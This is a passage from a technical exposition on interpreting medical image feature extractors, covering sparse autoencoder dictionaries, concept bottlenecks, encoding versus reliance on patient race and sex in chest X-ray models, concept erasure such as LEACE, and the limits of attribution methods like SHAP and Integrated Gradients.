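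Absorption can make names wrong in a more systematic way. Suppose the direction t represents tennis, the direction r, at right angles to t, represents a racket, and every picture of a racket is also a picture of tennis. A picture of a racket then has the representation t + r. A dictionary containing t and r reconstructs it with an activation of 1 for each, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary containing t and the combined direction (t + r)/√2 reconstructs it with the combined direction alone, at an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favors the second dictionary. The direction named "tennis" is then inactive on exactly the pictures that show a racket.

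Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, evaluated several autoencoders trained on images and found that absorption systematically damaged the relation between general and specific concepts. Because of absorption, someone who searches a collection for pictures with no "tennis" activation would get pictures of tennis rackets. They also describe a soft form, in which the general direction grows weaker as the specific one grows stronger.

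### What the dictionary leaves out

Colin and colleagues' autoencoders reconstructed 71 to 90 per cent of the variance in the representations. No direction in the dictionary captures the rest, though a classifier head may still use it.

The activations as a whole can also contain information that has no direction of its own. Klotz and colleagues found that linear probes trained on the original representations predicted the annotated attributes considerably better than the best-matching sets of dictionary directions did, for every type and size of dictionary. A hospital that finds no direction for "pacemaker" in a dictionary should therefore still run a probe.

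An extractor does not have a single correct dictionary. When Colin and colleagues retrained each autoencoder from a different random start, between 50 per cent (CLIP) and 84 per cent (DINOv2) of the original directions had a counterpart in the new dictionary. They used a generous threshold, counting any two directions less than 60 degrees apart as counterparts. Repeatability does not indicate clarity, since DINOv2 had the most repeatable directions and the worst location score.

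Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder's features are meaningful. Wesp and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the output of an untrained network, which reconstructed up to 91.5 per cent of the variance. But classifiers built on their features recognised anatomy poorly, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.65.

### Whether a classifier relies on a direction

With a linear head, the effect of each direction on the score can be calculated exactly. Substituting the reconstruction into the head's formula gives

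w·h + a = (a + w·d₀) + z₁(w·d₁) + … + z_m(w·d_m) + w·(h − ĥ)

where a is the head's constant. Direction k adds z_k(w·d_k) to the score, and deleting it from the representation removes exactly that much. The last term is the part of the score that no direction in the dictionary accounts for. Anyone who explains a decision by its top five directions ought to report that term too, because it can be large even when the reconstruction is good.

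However, the calculation is about a change to the representation, not to the patient. A real change in heart size might alter a dozen directions at once, including some named for other things. Testing whether the head relies on heart size requires pictures that differ only in heart size, comparable to the edited bird pictures.

In a deeper model, the effect of a direction passes through further layers, so researchers can't determine it directly from the weights. They can measure it by steering, which means increasing one activation and running the rest of the model. This is slow for large dictionaries, so it would help if a faster attribution method such as SHAP could predict the effects of steering. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP can do this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*.

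They worked with text instead of images, using the language model GPT-2 Small and a dictionary of 32,768 directions for its seventh layer. They trained two classifiers on the activations, one linear and one a small neural network, to recognise positive film reviews. Both were right about three quarters of the time. They used SHAP to score each direction's contribution to the classifier. To steer the language model, they increased one activation at a time and recorded the change in how likely the model was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

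For 116 frequently active directions, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP scores and the size of the steering effects was 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the neural network. The scores did not predict whether steering would push the model towards "wonderful" or "awful" (correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero), but the linear classifier's weights did (correlation of 0.41).

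The result is limited evidence about SHAP because SHAP explained the added classifiers, while steering changed the output of GPT-2 itself, and the two may use different directions. For the linear classifier, the SHAP scores are exact, so a mismatch there can't come from errors in computing them. Averaging probably also contributes to the mismatch. Each of the linear classifier's scores is a weight multiplied by the difference between the activation and its average. Over many sentences, positive and negative differences nearly cancel, so the averaged score loses the sign of the weight. Scores for single sentences predicted the sign of an effect better than averaged scores, but for the linear classifier the correlation was still only 0.14 when only active directions were counted.

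Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that even when several attribution methods pick out the same direction, researchers still need to change it and see what happens. On the neural network, SHAP and two other attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but all three agreed poorly with the steering effects.

### Forcing the decision through named concepts

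Instead of explaining a finished classifier, engineers can build one that has to use named concepts. Koh and colleagues proposed this design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. On top of a frozen extractor it has two stages:

c_j = σ(v_j·h + b_j) for each concept j

score = σ(u₁c₁ + … + u_k c_k + a)

Engineers train the concept scores c₁ to c_k on labels such as "enlarged heart" or "fluid around the lung". The head takes only those scores as input. A doctor can check each score, correct a wrong one and see how the decision changes.

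The design guarantees that the decision depends on the concept scores, but the scores can contain information besides the concepts, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the score for an enlarged heart is 0.1 or 0.9 for patients from one hospital and 0.3 or 0.7 for patients from another. A threshold of 0.5 gives the correct label for every patient, but the score also identifies the hospital, and a flexible head can use that information.

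With many concepts, even a linear head can use information in the concept scores that has little to do with the concepts' names. Before σ is applied, each of the k scores is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h. If there are at least as many concepts as coordinates, and enough of the sums are linearly independent, all of h can be recovered from them. A linear head on 768 such sums can then reproduce any linear head on a 768-number representation, whatever the concepts are called. Fewer concepts pass on less information, but 50 concepts still give the head 50 numbers rather than 50 yes-or-no answers. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a bottleneck works through its concepts. One check is to replace the concept directions with random ones. If accuracy hardly drops, it did not depend much on which concepts were chosen.

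The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders, which some researchers use as bottlenecks because training them requires no concept labels. Olson and colleagues trained linear heads on the autoencoders' activations instead of the original representations. ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 83.2 to 83.8 per cent for DINOv2 and from 79.7 to 81.9 for CLIP. But there were eight times as many activations as original coordinates, so the bottleneck was not narrow. On paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 75.2 to 66.3 per cent.

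Classifiers lose more performance when the bottleneck is small enough for a person to read through. Wesp and colleagues limited their anatomy classifiers to ten directions and report that these kept 87.8 per cent of the original AUC for BiomedParse and 82.4 per cent for DINOv3. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC fell from 0.907 to about 0.80 for BiomedParse and from 0.912 to about 0.75 for DINOv3. BiomedParse therefore lost over a quarter of its advantage over guessing, and DINOv3 lost nearly two fifths.

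Engineers have tried several ways to reduce leakage. One is to train the concept scores before the head and without the task labels. Training then no longer rewards leakage, but the scores may still carry extra information by accident, as the argument about weighted sums shows. Another is to round each score to 0 or 1, which limits it to one bit. Rounding lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete, because the head can no longer get the missing information from the decimals. Havasi and colleagues (2022) therefore combined rounded concepts with a side channel, which carries whatever information the concepts leave out, without naming it. This makes the use of extra information explicit, but the part of the decision that goes through the side channel is as hard to explain as before.

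Another repair is to find the unwanted information and delete it. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried this on a classifier that predicts whether prostate cancer will return within five years. They trained a dictionary of 3,840 directions on a frozen extractor's representations of tissue images. The image collection included 8,141 samples, each scanned under two protocols, so a linear classifier could learn to tell the protocols apart without also learning differences between patients. They ranked the directions by their weights in the protocol classifier, set the top ones to zero and trained the relapse classifier on the rest, using images from only one protocol.

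Removing these directions improved predictions on images from other protocols, but it also showed that the dictionary had only partly separated scanner effects from biology. The best number of directions to remove depended on whether the test images came from a protocol seen in training or a new one, so a hospital with a new scanner can't be sure how many to remove. The ranking could also completely miss a scanner difference spread over hundreds of directions, each with a small weight.

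## Why encoded information need not be used

A classifier relies on a characteristic if changing only that characteristic would change the classifier's output. A probe doesn't change the characteristic, so it can't test whether the classifier relies on it.

### A representation with two coordinates

Let d be the severity of a disease and s the patient's sex, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. Suppose an extractor produces

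h = (d + s, d − s)

Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 2s, so a linear probe can read sex without error. A head with weights (1, 1) outputs (d + s) + (d − s) = 2d. This head doesn't rely on sex, even though both coordinates it uses depend on sex, because a change of sex raises one by as much as it lowers the other. A head with weights (1, 0) outputs d + s. It does rely on sex, because changing a patient from female to male adds 2 to the score. The probe gives the same perfect result in both cases because its result depends only on the coordinates, not on the head.

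If h moves by u when only the characteristic changes, the score of a linear head with weights w changes by the inner product w·u. Here u is (2, −2), so w·u is 0 for the first head and 2 for the second. With 768 coordinates, a huge number of heads satisfy w·u = 0. Training will rarely produce one of them exactly, so in practice the size of w·u is what matters.

Whether the head relies on sex depends largely on the labels. If they record d accurately, the weights (1, 1) fit them perfectly, up to a scale factor. But if doctors have recognised the disease more readily in men, the labels might follow d + 0.5s instead. The best weights are then (0.75, 0.25), and the head relies on sex, even though the extractor and the probe's score have not changed.

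It is hard to say what changing only a patient's sex would mean in a real X-ray, because breast tissue, body size and heart size differ along with it. Changing only race is even harder to define. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) define race as a social, political and legal construct, which does not correspond to any part of an image. Researchers therefore usually edit the representation instead of varying the patient's attributes, or look for indirect signs that the classifier relies on those attributes.

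### The dispute over race in chest X-rays

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of that study, started an argument about which indirect signs count. In it, networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and disease labels reached 0.61 at most. The networks still worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Radiologists can't predict race from X-rays, so if a diagnostic model misclassified Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same images would have no way of noticing the pattern.

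Banerjee and colleagues then tested whether a network trained to detect disease also picks up race. They froze the network, replaced its last layer and trained the new one to predict race. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. They concluded that such models are likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

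The experiment cannot support the second half of that conclusion. The disease head was removed before the race layer was added, so the three figures would have been the same with any other disease head on the same frozen network, including one that ignored race completely.

The main tables of the 2022 journal version no longer include this test, but its discussion still includes the claim that AI models "appear to make use of this capability". The claim is based on the networks' ability to recognise race and the unequal performance that other researchers had reported. Together, these two facts are a good reason to investigate, but they could be unconnected, since performance can also differ between groups because of errors in the labels or because there were few training examples from one group.

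In their paper on protected characteristics, Glocker and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks, naming an object's colour and naming its shape. The tasks might need entirely separate features. They might share features but weigh them differently, as disease and sex do in the two-coordinate example, where one is the sum of the coordinates and the other is the difference. Or their answers might be correlated, so that solving one task partly solves the other. A disease model that shares features with race prediction may still be safe to use, but there is a danger when the answers to the two tasks are correlated.

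Retraining the last layer can show that two tasks don't have separate features, but it can't distinguish shared features from correlated answers. Glocker and colleagues therefore call a positive result necessary but not sufficient for showing use, and compare it to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. A very high score is no better evidence of use than a moderate one. In the two-coordinate example, the probe predicts sex perfectly, but the first head doesn't rely on sex at all.

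They also ran the test on extractors that could not have learned about race from X-rays. The table shows how well a new last layer predicted race on data from CheXpert, a public X-ray collection.

| Frozen extractor | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
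| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, yet it did as well as the disease networks at predicting race. It scored above 0.90 for sex as well. Race can evidently be read at this level without training on disease, much as MRI centres could be read from Rahbar's untrained networks. But these controls only address where the readable information comes from, so a disease head built on ImageNet features could still rely on race.

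To look for evidence of use, Glocker and colleagues trained a single network to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.86 instead of 0.87 for recognising scans without abnormalities. It predicted race much better than the retrained last layers had, by about 0.17 on average, which suggests that the disease network encoded race far more weakly than it could have. They then examined the main axes of variation in both networks' representations. In the joint network, sex dominated the first axis, disease the second, and race mostly the third and fourth. In the disease network, plots of the main axes showed no obvious pattern by sex or race. They cautiously interpreted this as shared features with different weights.

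Plots of feature vectors can easily miss information that the vectors contain. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) plotted vectors from six image-text extractors and found no clear pattern by sex, race or age, but simple classifiers could predict all three from the vectors. A linear probe on vectors from one of the extractors, MedImageInsight, predicted sex with an AUC of 0.98.

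The remaining results in the reply are mixed. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, the differences in error rates for "no finding" largely disappeared, so the make-up of the test set had probably caused them. But the network still detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) less well in Black patients, and its output for that condition was statistically associated with race. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race, but acknowledged that their methods could miss weak effects. The reply's reasoning holds, but it leaves open whether these particular networks use race.

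### Demographics in general-purpose extractors

The networks in that dispute learned from disease labels, but extractors trained more broadly also encode demographic characteristics, some of them well enough for a probe to identify these more accurately than people can. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared CheXzero, a CLIP-style extractor trained on chest X-rays and their reports, with three radiologists with more than ten years' experience, using the same 480 X-rays, balanced by age, sex and race. A linear probe on CheXzero's vectors recognised female patients with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than guessing on race. The comparison slightly favoured the probe, because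 it had learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice.

CheXzero's rate of missed disease also varied more across demographic groups than radiologists' did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the encoded information "might drive" this disparity, but they did not test whether it does.

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) came closer to connecting encoded information with its use. It studied an extractor trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, which were labelled normal or abnormal based on their reports. On the three axes that captured most of the disease information, 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or racial groups showed significant differences, against 4 of 12 for a network trained directly on the disease task. Classifiers built on the extractor also performed less evenly across groups. For pleural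 effusion, their accuracy on Black patients, measured as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, was 10.7 to 11.6 per cent below the average across groups. Classifiers that used race could produce this result, but so could feature vectors that hold less useful information about disease in some groups.

Another approach is to look for demographic patterns in the scores. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) fitted a regression that predicts a head's score from the patient's age, sex and race, and called the coefficients the influence of those characteristics. They used the same extractor and X-rays from MIMIC, another public collection. The regression's score for pleural effusion was 0.694 lower for Black patients than for White patients of the same age and sex, which halves the odds.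 But a head that ignores race will also give lower scores to a group in which the disease is less common. In the MIMIC sample that Glocker and colleagues used for their reply, 27 per cent of White patients' scans and 16 per cent of Black patients' scans were labelled with effusion, a difference that also roughly halves the odds. Some or all of the coefficient may therefore reflect how often each group's scans were labelled with the disease.

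In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (November 2026), Askari and Golnari distinguish encoding from "exposure", by which they mean that an attacker can work out whether a patient's scans were in the training data. For each combination of extractor and type of head, they trained 200 heads, each on a random half of the patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100. The attack compares a patient's scores from those 100 heads with the scores from the other 100.

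On CheXpert, linear probes predicted sex from the three extractors' features with AUCs of 0.89 to 1.00, age with 0.78 to 0.90, and race with 0.68 to 0.78. If encoding caused exposure, the patients whose demographics were easiest to predict should have been the easiest to identify. But all 72 correlations between the two were at most 0.035, close enough to zero for Askari and Golnari to rule out any but a negligible relationship. The only exceptions were in a second collection, where patients whose age was clearly encoded had slightly lower exposure.

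The choice of head mattered far more. On RAD-DINO's vectors, the attack had an AUC of 0.694 against linear heads and 0.907 against small neural networks trained for 30 passes through the data, although the networks were no better at detecting disease. These results don't measure reliance, since a head can leak its training data without using anyone's sex, or use sex without leaking the data. But Askari and Golnari also erased the demographic information and retrained the heads, which gives more direct evidence about reliance.

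### Testing reliance by removal

If a head relies on a characteristic, removing that characteristic from the representation should change what the head does. Elazar and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2021, called amnesic probing, and applied it to the language model BERT. They trained a linear probe to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, and deleted the direction the probe used:

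h′ = h − (v·h)v

where v is the probe's weights scaled to length 1. A new probe can often find the same property along another direction, so they repeated the step until probes did no better than guessing. (A property with several categories loses several directions at each step.) They then passed the edited vectors through the rest of BERT and recorded how its word predictions changed.

Removing a property can take hundreds of directions, and deleting that many would damage almost any model. As a control, Elazar and colleagues therefore deleted the same number of random directions and counted only the damage beyond what this caused. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on the property. The control is imperfect because one set of directions can hold much more information than another set of the same size.

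LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the repeated deletions with a single calculation. For a characteristic with two values, it is

h′ = h − [a·(h − μ)]m, where a = Σ⁻¹m / (mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

Here m is the difference between the two groups' average vectors, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Since a·m = 1, the edit removes exactly the difference between the averages. Once the averages are equal, a logistic regression can do no better on the data used for the calculation than give everyone the same probability. Of the linear edits that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the vectors least on average.

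In the two-coordinate example, let d and s be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then m = (2, −2) and a = (0.25, −0.25), so LEACE subtracts (s, −s) and leaves (d, d). The head with weights (1, 1) still outputs 2d, while the head with weights (1, 0) now outputs d instead of d + s. The test therefore correctly shows that only the second head uses s.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC, six extractors, ten findings and 24 patient characteristics. They used linear regression to predict each vector from a characteristic, subtracted the prediction, trained a new head on what remained and recorded how far its AUC fell.

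| Characteristic | AUC of a linear probe | Average fall in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Of the three characteristics, the most readable mattered least. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding among these patients best predicted the fall, explaining 50.6 per cent of the variance. Adding the probe's AUC explained only another 0.6 per cent. The ranking of the 24 characteristics was almost identical across the six extractors, with correlations of at least 0.969, so it seems to depend mainly on the patients and their diseases. The ranking may differ at another hospital, but Kim and colleagues could not check this because they had no second collection with the necessary medical records.

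### What removal leaves behind, and what it takes away

Linear erasure can leave plenty of information that a nonlinear classifier can recover. After Askari and Golnari applied LEACE to RAD-DINO's vectors, the AUC for predicting sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683 with a linear probe, but only to 0.994 with a small neural network. The linear probe's AUC may have stayed above 0.5 because they fitted LEACE to single images but probed each patient's average vector. Kim and colleagues could also still predict sex and race with a neural network after their subtraction, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91.

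For example, suppose that along some direction half the men have the value 2, half have −2, and all the women have 0. Both averages are 0, so LEACE removes nothing, but squaring the value reveals everyone's sex. A neural network head could use the squared value. Even a linear head could treat the sexes differently, since a threshold of 1 would flag half the men and none of the women.

Kim and colleagues repeated the test on five characteristics with a nonlinear form of erasure and a random-direction control. The order of the effects stayed the same, and sex and race had about a fifth of the effect of heart failure. The linear method is therefore less likely to have missed a large effect, though traces of sex and race again remained after erasure.

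Erasing information about sex can also erase information about the disease. Suppose the disease is more severe in men on average, so that d = e + 0.5s, where e is unrelated to sex. Erasing everything that predicts sex now leaves (e, e). The head with weights (1, 1), which doesn't rely on sex, used to output 2d = 2e + s and now outputs 2e. Its scores change and measure severity less accurately, so we would wrongly conclude from the test that the head relies on sex.

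The large effect of heart failure in Kim and colleagues' table may be partly of this kind. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to build up in and around the lungs, which are among the findings the heads were trained to detect. Kim and colleagues state that their measure is associational, not causal. The probes have the same problem. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* suggests that networks predict race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups, so erasing "race" might erase those characteristics.

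A small effect is also ambiguous if the experimenter trains a new head after the removal. Suppose the correct answer is d, and the head in use has weights (1, 0), so it outputs d + s and relies on sex. A new head would predict d perfectly whether it was trained on the original vectors or the erased vectors (d, d), so the comparison would show no loss. Retraining tests whether a good head needs the characteristic. To test whether a particular head uses it, the experimenter has to keep that head's weights and give it the edited vectors, as amnesic probing does with the later layers of BERT. But those vectors may be unlike any the head was trained on, which could itself change the output.

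The effect of removing information also depends on how performance is measured. When Kim and colleagues removed age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation together, the AUC fell by 0.026, but the differences in AUC between sexes and between age groups did not shrink. When Askari and Golnari erased sex, race and age, one gap between age groups did shrink. Before erasure, classifiers built on BiomedCLIP, an image-text extractor, wrongly called sick patients under 40 healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than sick patients in the largest age group. After erasure, the gap was 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, it fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

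These results may be compatible. A head that outputs d + s ranks men correctly among men and women correctly among women, so its AUC is perfect within each sex. But with a single threshold for everyone, it misses more sick women. Shifting a whole group's scores can therefore change the group's error rates without changing the AUC within that group. This is only one possible explanation, because the two studies also used different patients, heads and sets of erased characteristics. Even the large change doesn't prove that the original heads relied on age itself, because Askari and Golnari retrained their heads, and erasing age also removes signs of disease that go with age.

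Removing race from the vectors has so far done little to reduce unequal performance. In Kim and colleagues' study, the gap in AUC between racial groups was 0.071 before they removed race and 0.070 afterwards. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation as well widened it to 0.079. Askari and Golnari saw the Black-White gap in missed disease shrink with BiomedCLIP, but the change was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and with RAD-DINO the gap barely changed. A hospital that only removed race from its vectors could easily still have the disparity it was trying to fix.

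### Influence that a probe can barely detect

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count one to ten black shapes on a blank background, and it learned to do so without error. Like RAD-DINO, the network has one vector for each patch and one for the whole image.

Activation patching is a way to test whether a vector inside a network influences the network's answer. The experimenter runs the network on two images, copies a vector from the first run into the same layer of the second, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. If the answer for the second image moves towards the answer for the first, the copied vector influenced it.

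In one pair of images, the first contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the square, in the same place. Huang and Chang copied the square's vector from the first run into the second. When they did this in the middle layers, the answer changed from one to two, even though the second image already had a square there. The square's vector evidently contained some information about how many shapes were in its image, although linear probes could recover little of the count from such vectors at that depth.

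In the final layers the pattern reversed. Probes on the shapes' vectors now gave the right count more than 90 per cent of the time, but copying those vectors no longer changed the answer. Probes could read the count from the extra vector by the middle layers, also with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying it changed the answer only near the end. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the extra vector is still receiving information from the shapes in the middle layers, so later layers overwrite anything copied into it. Once it has received the count, the copies left in the shapes' vectors no longer affect the answer.

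The probing test required the exact count, whereas the copying test only required the answer to move in the right direction. With three shapes in the first image and one in the second, copying the vector of the shape they shared raised the answer to two but never to three. So the vectors held no precise count, as the probes indicated, but they still influenced the answer. The study covers one small network and 20 pairs of images, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but not how common it is.

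The same mismatch can occur with a single number. Let h = d + s, where severity d follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 in both sexes, and s is again 1 or −1. A head that outputs h gives every man a score 2 points higher than it would give a woman with the same severity. But severity varies so much that h predicts sex with an AUC of only about 0.56, and a researcher who saw only that AUC might well miss the problem.

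## What feature attribution can and cannot show about a decision

Patients and doctors rarely see the result of a probe or an erasure test. If they get any explanation of a system's decision, it is usually a heat map over the image or a list of scores for the columns of a table. These are attributions, like the label-free importance scores described earlier, but they explain the head's output and so depend on both the feature extractor and the head.

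### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Let F(x) = g(f(x)) be the output for input x. With a logistic regression head, it is easiest to explain the total before σ converts it into a probability.

The gradient score of input feature j is ∂F/∂x_j, the rate at which the output F changes when x_j increases slightly and the other features stay the same. It can miss features that mattered. Suppose F(x) equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At x = 2 the score is zero, although lowering x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

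Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by comparing the input with a baseline x̄:

IG_j = (x_j − x̄_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_j (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

The score for feature j is the average slope for that feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the change in the feature between those two points. With a baseline of 0, the average slope in the example is 0.5 and the change is 2, so the score is 1.

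SHAP also starts from a baseline, but switches the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's score is the change in the output when that feature switches, averaged over all possible orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from lending. With an approved applicant as the baseline, missed payments raise the log-odds of default by 3 and recent credit inquiries raise them by 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of credit raise them by 4, but only when they occur together. Whichever of those two switches second gets the full 4, so each scores 2 on average. Missed payments and inquiries therefore score highest, even though correcting the credit history alone would lower the log-odds by 4.

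Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete, meaning that their scores add up to the model's output F(x) minus its output for a baseline. The baseline is necessary because, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves, scores cannot add up to F(x) itself. For example, if a model always outputs 5, no feature affects the output, so every feature should get a score of zero, and the total would be 0 instead of 5.

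The choice of baseline can hide what a classifier uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes common options, including all zeros, the average input and a blurred copy of the image. On a chest X-ray, the air around a collapsed lung looks dark. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, however much the classifier depends on that darkness.

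SHAP usually averages over many baselines taken from the training data. Values for the features that have not been switched yet can come from anyone in the data, or only from people who match on the features already switched. Suppose the model is F = x₁, x₂ is always a copy of x₁, and both average zero. For a person with the value 1, filling in from anyone gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Filling in from matching people gives each a score of 0.5, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. The second method therefore gives x₂ credit for being informative about x₁, even though the model does not use x₂.

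### From the head back to the pixels

For a linear head with weights w, the chain rule gives

∂F/∂x_i = w₁ ∂h₁/∂x_i + w₂ ∂h₂/∂x_i + … + w₇₆₈ ∂h₇₆₈/∂x_i

Integrated Gradients and SHAP attributions combine in the same way. The heat map for the decision is a weighted sum of 768 heat maps, one for each coordinate of the representation, as Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Probe*. The frozen extractor fixes those 768 maps for each image, so training the head changes only their weights.

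We could also attribute the score to the coordinates of h instead of the pixels. For a linear head, coordinate k contributes exactly w_k(h_k − h̄_k), where h̄ is the baseline representation. But the coordinates have no predefined meaning, and their contributions depend on the choice of axes. For example, if h = (1, 3), the weights are (1, 1) and the baseline is zero, the coordinates contribute 1 and 3. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, h becomes (2.83, 1.41) and the weights become (1.41, 0). The score is still 4, but the first coordinate now contributes all of it.

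Two heads that choose among several classes can make identical predictions but give different pixel scores. Such a head usually has a weight vector for each class and turns the class scores into probabilities with softmax, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adds the same heat map to every class's explanation. Gairola and colleagues built two heads that made identical predictions for every image and compared their maps on grids of pictures. In one example, 65.7 per cent of one head's positive attribution for a bighorn sheep fell on the picture of the sheep, compared with 11.9 per cent of the other's.

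The proposed remedy is to train the head with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, which removes the freedom to add the same vector to every class's weights. The resulting maps concentrated more on labelled objects for extractors trained in several ways, including DINO and CLIP. That makes the maps easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful, since a classifier may rely on the background. Explaining the difference between two class scores also solves the problem, because the added vector cancels. A pneumonia head with a single output doesn't have this problem.

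### Where, but not what

Even an accurate heat map does not show what the classifier detected at the highlighted spot. For example, two models could receive the same two-pixel region, with brightness 4 on the left and 0 on the right. One model outputs the sum of the pixels, which measures brightness, and the other outputs the left pixel minus the right, which measures contrast. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients and SHAP assign 4 to the left pixel and 0 to the right for both models, so the heat maps are identical. But if both pixels became brighter by 2, the first model's output would rise from 4 to 8, while the second's would stay at 4.

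A bright patch over the lower left lung in an attribution map doesn't show which property of that region the classifier used. The tissue there may be unusually dense or have an unusual outline, or the scanner may have left a typical pattern of noise. A radiologist will naturally assume that the classifier used whatever they can see there.

Heat maps cannot highlight general properties of an image, such as the overall contrast that a scanner produces, because these properties do not belong to particular pixels. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, found that heat maps led people to notice the highlighted details and suggest that these mattered to the classifier. The study warns that heat maps might also lead people to give general properties too little weight.

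### A proof that the scores can be uninformative

Many people read an attribution as a prediction: a positive score means that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score near zero means that changing it would do little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. The proof has four premises:

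1. The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a feature's score is what it would get from its own function alone.
3. The class of possible models is rich. Whatever the model does near x, the class includes versions that continue it elsewhere in different piecewise linear ways. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
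4. The baseline is distant, meaning that at least part of it lies outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about.

Suppose a model uses only feature j. Given the first two premises, the score of j must be F(x) minus the average output over the baseline, and all other features must score zero. This formula does not include the slope at x. We can therefore keep the model's behaviour near x fixed and change the function far away, where the baseline lies, to give j any score we like. By doing this for one model that rises near x and another that falls there, we can give both the same scores, so the scores alone cannot show whether a model rises or falls near x.

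The theorem limits how well any test that uses the scores can perform. If a test recognises every rising model at least 80 per cent of the time, it must get some falling model wrong at least 80 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the test is therefore no better than guessing "rising" at random 80 per cent of the time.

A small example shows the problem. Let

F = x₁(1.5 − x₁) + x₂

with the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero. The model is a sum of one-feature functions, so x₁ gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and x₂ gets 1, from both Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The scores add up to F(1, 1) = 1.5, as they should. But the slope for x₁ is 1.5 − 2x₁, which is −0.5 at the input. Raising x₁ to 1.1 lowers the output from 1.5 to 1.44. The attribution is positive because the slope was positive for most of the way from the baseline. The model 0.5x₁ + x₂ has exactly the same attributions, and there raising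 x₁ does raise the output.

If we replace 1.5 with 1, the attribution of x₁ becomes 0 and the slope becomes −1, so a zero score doesn't mean that the feature has no effect either. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials that concluded features had no effect because their Shapley values were close to zero.

The theorem limits what users can infer from attribution methods that have both completeness and linearity. Later papers sometimes misstate it as a proof that the two properties are incompatible, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

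### How often the scores mislead

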